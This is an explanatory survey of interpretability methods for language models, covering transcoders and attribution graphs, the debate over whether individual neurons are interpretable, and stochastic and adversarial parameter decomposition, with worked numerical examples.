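A sparse autoencoder describes what the stream contains at one point, but not how the network gets from there to the next point. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain, its features typically combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP block therefore depends on what else is in the stream. For example, adding 1 to a neuron's input raises its activation by 1 if the neuron is already active, but does nothing if its input was −2.

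They explored transcoders as a way round this. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i\,\|w_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

JumpReLU, a common choice of activation function, keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector $w_{\text{dec},i}$. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

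A transcoder feature works like a neuron in the original block, so it has the form of a heuristic. But the transcoder has many more features than the block has neurons, and only a few of the features are active at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from every feature at or before it:

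$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

All the layers train together, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|w^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $w^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is the concatenation of all of a feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is closer to a count of active features.

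The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's open model Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

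### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors in each layer add up, and a substitute that disagrees with the original on half the prompts can't explain much of the original's behavior.

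So for each prompt, researchers make two corrections to the substitute model. First, they run the original model, record its attention weights and the divisors it uses for rescaling, and hold these fixed in the substitute. Second, they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The corrected substitute matches the original's activations and output exactly. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

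With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on the input of another is linear. The graph has a node for every active feature at every position, as well as for token embeddings, error terms and likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well what it writes matches what the target reads, summed over every route through the stream and the fixed attention heads. Say the source has an activation of 2 and writes along $(1, 0.5)$, and the target reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weight is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, and the edge is 2. If the two are at different positions, and the only head between them has an attention weight of 0.9 and copies vectors unchanged, the edge is 1.8. Apart from any constant bias, the edges into a feature add up to its input before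 the threshold, so they account for its activation completely.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. For example, if a node supplies 40% of the input to a second node, which supplies half the input to the answer, this path gives the first node an influence of 0.2. By default they keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

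The researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three as one. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping is hard to avoid because transcoders often split one role among many features. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

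A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test with interventions. They change the activations of a supernode, write the altered MLP outputs into the original model over a range of layers, and let the later layers run. If feature A writes what feature B reads, suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, so the main test is whether the change also affects the features that depend on B and the model's answer.

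Researchers often have to push features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found the state first and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

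In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated features for saying "Austin", and also raised the logit of "Austin" directly. The graph also had positive edges directly from Dallas to Austin, which are weaker evidence of memorisation.

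To test the two-step route, the researchers fixed their labels and groups, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

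They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence in the example because it shows that the model uses the Texas step. A random network couldn't produce this result, even if its features looked interpretable, because it hasn't learned any state capitals. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

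The swap doesn't rule out a contribution from the direct route. The graph also records only one run, so it shows Texas information reaching the answer, but not how the model stores the locations of cities in general.

### What the error terms hide

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

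Ameisen and colleagues measure the missing part with two scores. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes, weighted by their importance, that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because errors compound along a path. If every node on a five-step path gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. On one sample prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

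Error terms have no incoming edges in the graph, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards often use such text.

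Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

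In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations describe reimplementing the method on smaller open models. They reproduced many of the original findings, but error terms were often so common that they blocked the important circuits.

### Why heads attend where they do

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges linear but leaves out how the model computed those weights. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. The same gap makes the graph for a multiple-choice question nearly useless, because the model picks its answer by attending to the correct option.

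Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this. A head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$, before softmax, is a product of the streams at both positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

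Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the matrix the head uses to compare them. The pairs with the largest terms contributed most to the head's attention score. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge. This is difficult with transcoder graphs because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer, and gave up the linear treatment of MLP blocks.

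In the Aunt Sally text, the important heads at the second "Aunt" attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from only the inputs that determine where these heads attend made the model suggest generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, heads attended to features for a correct answer. The researchers could change the model's choice to another option by moving those features.

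The researchers also found an unexpected way that the model checks whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. The model apparently uses these heads instead of recalling the banana's colour and comparing it with "yellow". Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Some of the same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

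But positions compete for attention, and the method can't yet automatically identify why a head attended to one position over the others. Error terms also hid how the model computed the "correct answer" features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead look for low-dimensional signals that one part of the model writes and a head then uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces that drive attention in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and divides attention scores among them.

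### The right output by another route

A transcoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks, but its loss doesn't require it to compute them in the same way. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, uses a layer that computes absolute values to show that the two computations can differ. Suppose such a layer turns $(2, -1, 3)$ into $(2, 1, 3)$. A general solution has one feature for positive and one for negative values of each number, so three features are active here. But if this exact input occurs very often in training, the sparsity penalty favours a single feature that activates on it and writes $(2, 1, 3)$. The transcoder then memorises a case that the model handles with a general rule. According to the note, how far they can differ is limited, because a transcoder has to match the model's real activations after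 each step.

Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps, so the circuits they produce have more room to diverge from the model's actual computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

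Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example of a cross-layer transcoder hiding part of a model's computation. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept activating each other.

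Because transcoders tend to remove intermediate steps, the Texas step in the Dallas example is unlikely to be an artifact, and the California swap independently confirms that it is real. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin are more doubtful, since we would expect to see them if the transcoder had shortened a longer path.

The general measurements are mixed. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the similarity fell over further layers. Imitating the original's output more closely doesn't necessarily raise the replacement score. In the joint report, extra training brought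 the predictions of a GPT-2 substitute closer to the original's, but its score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Another check is to trace a mechanism that is already known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on this model and traced the prompt.

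The transcoder's features clearly had to do with larger numbers, but they divided the computation differently than the neurons did. The most influential feature promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it would support 62 even after a start of 90. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

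Transcoders may make a model's computation look more like a patchwork of heuristics than it is. The joint report warns that they can "shatter" geometric structure, because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. For example, other researchers found that models represent numbers on a helix, but attribution graphs show a table of separate cases.

Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why some patchwork is unavoidable in addition. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly has an input of the form $p(x) + q(y)$. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

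$$p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) > 0$$

and regrouping the terms shows that it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. (A positive threshold doesn't change the argument.) No such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so something has to come in between. The same limit applies to the model's neurons, but it doesn't determine whether they fill the gap with the same table as the transcoder.

### Interference weights

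An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find rules that hold for all prompts, one could look at virtual weights, the fixed part of the connections between features. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of what one writes and what the other reads. But superposition makes nearly all features overlap a little. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights linked features that were never active together in a large sample of text.

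In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied such connections in a transformer small enough to examine closely, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and wrote out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

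The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because 4,096 tokens share a stream of 256 dimensions, and training can't adjust each pair of tokens separately. Useless or harmful weights that result from this sharing are called interference weights.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities:

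$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over the model's output probabilities $p$. Suppose a weight adds 0.2 to one token's logit. If the token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.01$ and the effectiveness is 0.005. If the probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.00002. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths have already made its target unlikely, as happens with "utions".

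Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss on average. A negative value means removing the weight lowers the loss. Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation, so the researchers estimated it only for samples of weights.

A weight's size predicted its helpfulness poorly, and its effectiveness predicted it better. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though weights of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats.

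But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were tiny. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but even that is more than twice the original parameter count. Removing interference therefore leaves a very long list of rules even for one layer, which is discouraging for a programme that hopes to list a model's rules. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of components is the cause, and that the same model could look much sparser if, for example, its tokens were grouped by language or part of speech.

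## Can a network's own neurons serve as the components?

Researchers can study the neurons already in the MLP blocks, as most of the arithmetic studies did, instead of training a substitute for the blocks. This avoids the reconstruction errors of transcoders and the risk that a substitute reaches the right output by a different route from the model's. Most researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed uninterpretable on ordinary text, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

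### A neuron as an if-then rule

As Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, $a_u(x)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$, to the residual stream. The input changes only the activation, so a neuron works like a rule that adds this vector when the stream matches a certain pattern, and adds more of it the better the match.

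In many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen models discussed below, the "if" part has two factors:

$$a_u(x) = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}}_u), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate. If the gate reading is 3 and the second reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. If the gate reading is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.3 for either second reading.

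Researchers call a neuron's positive and negative activations its two poles. Different inputs can trigger the two poles, and they push the prediction in opposite directions, so one neuron can implement two rules.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against using neurons as components came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this as a sign of superposition, meaning that the network was storing "car" in neurons otherwise unrelated to cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

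Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to explain neurons, and only about 1.7% were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Results like these led researchers to sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

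### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project. In October 2026, while at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

According to the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an account of the essay for a Chinese technology site, reports that the neuron also responds to jets of flame and to the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. These extra cases make the new reading convincing, since we would not expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to a fireboat.

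The older reading came partly from researchers' earlier practice of generating an artificial image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images even when the neuron was detecting something else. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed it most.

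The dog neurons turned out to detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both cars and dogs can fit this description, and later circuits for each use the information. Cammarata found nothing in the network that uses the combination of neurons to recover a hidden "car" feature.

He blames the unreadable last layer on InceptionV1's architecture. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

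In a harsher test of whether networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of room, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were readable, but they covered broader groups of related things. One neuron, for curves and loops, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

This result supports Cammarata, but it doesn't rule out superposition in general. In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare. Curves are common in photographs, so someone who believes in superposition might have predicted the same result. Language has far more rare features than an early layer of an image network.

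The essay is also about neurons, but superposition can occur in the residual stream too. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with neuron polysemanticity. Even if every neuron in a language model had a single function, the neurons' output vectors would still have to share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

### Recursive generalization

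Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before.

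The idea is plausible, and "do it yourself" is a good example because "diy" clearly connects the two ends. But longer chains explain less. 高 describes a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Some chain of associations links almost any two things, so a chain found afterwards is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if checkpoints saved throughout training showed that the offshoots appeared in that order. Cammarata says that watching neurons grow over training is now easier, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

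For anyone who wants a list of rules, it matters less whether "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron for a good reason or by accident, because the rule needs both conditions in its "if" part either way. A good reason makes the rule easier to remember, and perhaps makes it easier to guess what else will trigger the neuron.

### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many also have minor, related ones. Around 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

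The figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which a researcher could count once or twice. The figures also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to the ship and weakly to related topics such as other voyages and steam engines, so it has several related jobs rather than one if the weak activations are included.

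Tools can also make a neuron's activations look less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. The tool didn't show this because it used only the text before each activation.

Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication and says he included a number because early readers wanted one. The figure is also hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation have all changed.

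### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model doesn't rely on them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

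They also sorted each neuron's activations into modes. In each mode, the neuron plays a different role in the circuit, with different causes earlier in the network and different effects later. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered much more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

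But a small share of the neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

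This count fits poorly with the heuristics hypothesis. The guess in the original forum post was at most a million heuristics per forward pass, and at 286,000 neurons per token, a four-token prompt already exceeds that.

Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes an expert that processes every token, which the paper left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. The model needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. The Goodfire model may differ, since its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

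Counting the strongest activations probably overstates how many rules a particular prediction needs, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the next token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, instead used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output, and traced circuits from the neurons that contributed most. It found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. This weakens one of the main reasons for training a second network, at least for explaining particular behaviours. It also fits the arithmetic results, where about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

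### Reading what a neuron writes

Most older studies examined what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined what a neuron adds to the output. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate a neuron's output vector into tokens, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They tested three objections to using neurons as components.

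The first is that one neuron responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

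Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is evidence against a second objection, that concepts are represented differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The researchers confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the researchers consider the fact readable even though no single neuron holds it.

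The answer to the first objection is only partial, because the objection was about inputs and the 1% is about outputs. The "John" neuron has a simple effect but a complicated activation condition, and anyone predicting when it will be active still has to know about both the password cracker and the Gospel. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* describes this kind of disagreement in general terms. Researchers have called a unit monosemantic, or single-meaning, because it responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays one causal role. The same unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The "John" neuron plausibly has one causal role, but its inputs are not coherent in any ordinary sense.

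If 50 readable neurons together produce a fact, we can't tell from their labels how their contributions add up or which of them the model could do without. A companion post tests whether neurons are useful as detectors and in audits, uses that don't require a full account of how neurons combine.

### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiasm and sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting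 but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone can give sensible labels to 90% of poles and still not know exactly when each one activates, how strongly, or what thousands of them do together. Cammarata concedes that some people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The "hunch" charge was fairer in October than it is now, because the papers by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have since added measurements.

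### Clean, or only clean-looking?

A good label isn't enough to show that a neuron is clean, because people and language models can find a pattern in almost anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can find plausible explanations in random networks. Their title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

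The claim that 90% of neurons appear to have one main job needs a baseline. The natural one is a random direction in the same layer, which mixes the activations of many neurons. Researchers could run the same labelling procedure on both, without telling the labeller which is which. If 90% of the random directions also appear to have one main job, the figure reflects the labeller rather than the network. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline in their work on modes.

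*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* made a related comparison in AlexNet, an image network even older than InceptionV1, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. Cammarata could reply that this is because old architectures are messy. If so, the neuron-based explanations should be more complete and more interpretable in the same comparison on a modern model.

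The labels should also predict when neurons are active in text the labeller hasn't seen. In the Goodfire paper, a judge model given only a neuron's description was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Most random passages don't mention Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would do well. Passages about Utah or Denver would be a harder test, as would passages that activate the neuron only weakly.

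A stricter test in the same paper replaced a neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its description. Where activations were high, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, which is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Repeating the test with all the neurons in a layer at once, and then in several layers, would show whether the remaining errors stay small or build up. The model should keep working if the neurons are clean, but if they only look clean, it would fail as more of them were simulated, because their descriptions leave out things that matter.

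How accurate a neuron's description appears also depends on the text used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying descriptions on gibberish, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A description that fits the *Titanic* neuron on ordinary web pages may fail on such text, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

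## Can the weights themselves be split into mechanisms?

Neurons and transcoder features are ways of describing activations, but training adjusts the weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and identifies which parts the network needs for a given input. Like neurons, these parts come from the network itself, but they don't have to correspond to single neurons or attention heads. The same procedure works on both attention and MLP blocks.

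The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to split all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

### Rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and multiplies $u_c by the result, so it reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 3)$, the input $(2, 5)$ gives a dot product of 2 and an output of $(0, 6)$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

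The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents miss. Including it makes the sum exact by definition, so an exact sum isn't evidence for the split until training has made $\Delta$ small.

In the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component had a value for every weight in the network, rather than being rank-one. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so 10,000 APD components would take about 280 billion numbers. Each rank-one subcomponent of the same model takes at most 3,840.

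APD also required researchers to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and it worked only in a narrow range of settings. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and such estimates are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor, SPD, that addressed all three problems.

### Causal importance

SPD trains a function that gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the network's output. A value of 1 means that it has to stay. To check these predictions, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

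$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and runs the network with the masked matrices. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g = 0.6$, it lies between 0.6 and 1, and if $g = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. SPD draws $r$ at random. One part of the loss penalises any difference between the masked and the original output. Another penalises large values of $g$, because otherwise the function could simply call everything important.

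Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One of these, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. SPD was given 20 subcomponents, used one for each of the five features, and left the rest close to zero. The five subcomponents matched the directions of the network's own weights, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values, while APD's components were roughly 10% too short.

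APD and SPD disagreed on a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always in use together, which suggests a single mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD got this wrong because its number of active components was badly chosen. The disagreement is a reason for caution with larger models, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

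### Why every combination matters

Suppose a layer outputs 2 on some input. Subcomponent A contributes +5, subcomponent B contributes −5, and everything else contributes 2. Removing A and B together leaves the output at 2. Removing only A gives −3, and removing only B gives 7.

If we tested an explanation by removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, we could give both A and B an importance of 0 and pass. But with an importance of 0, each can take any mask, and the output becomes

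$$2 + 5m_A - 5m_B$$

which ranges from −3 to 7. It is certain to stay at 2 only if both masks are fixed at 1, so both subcomponents have to count as important.

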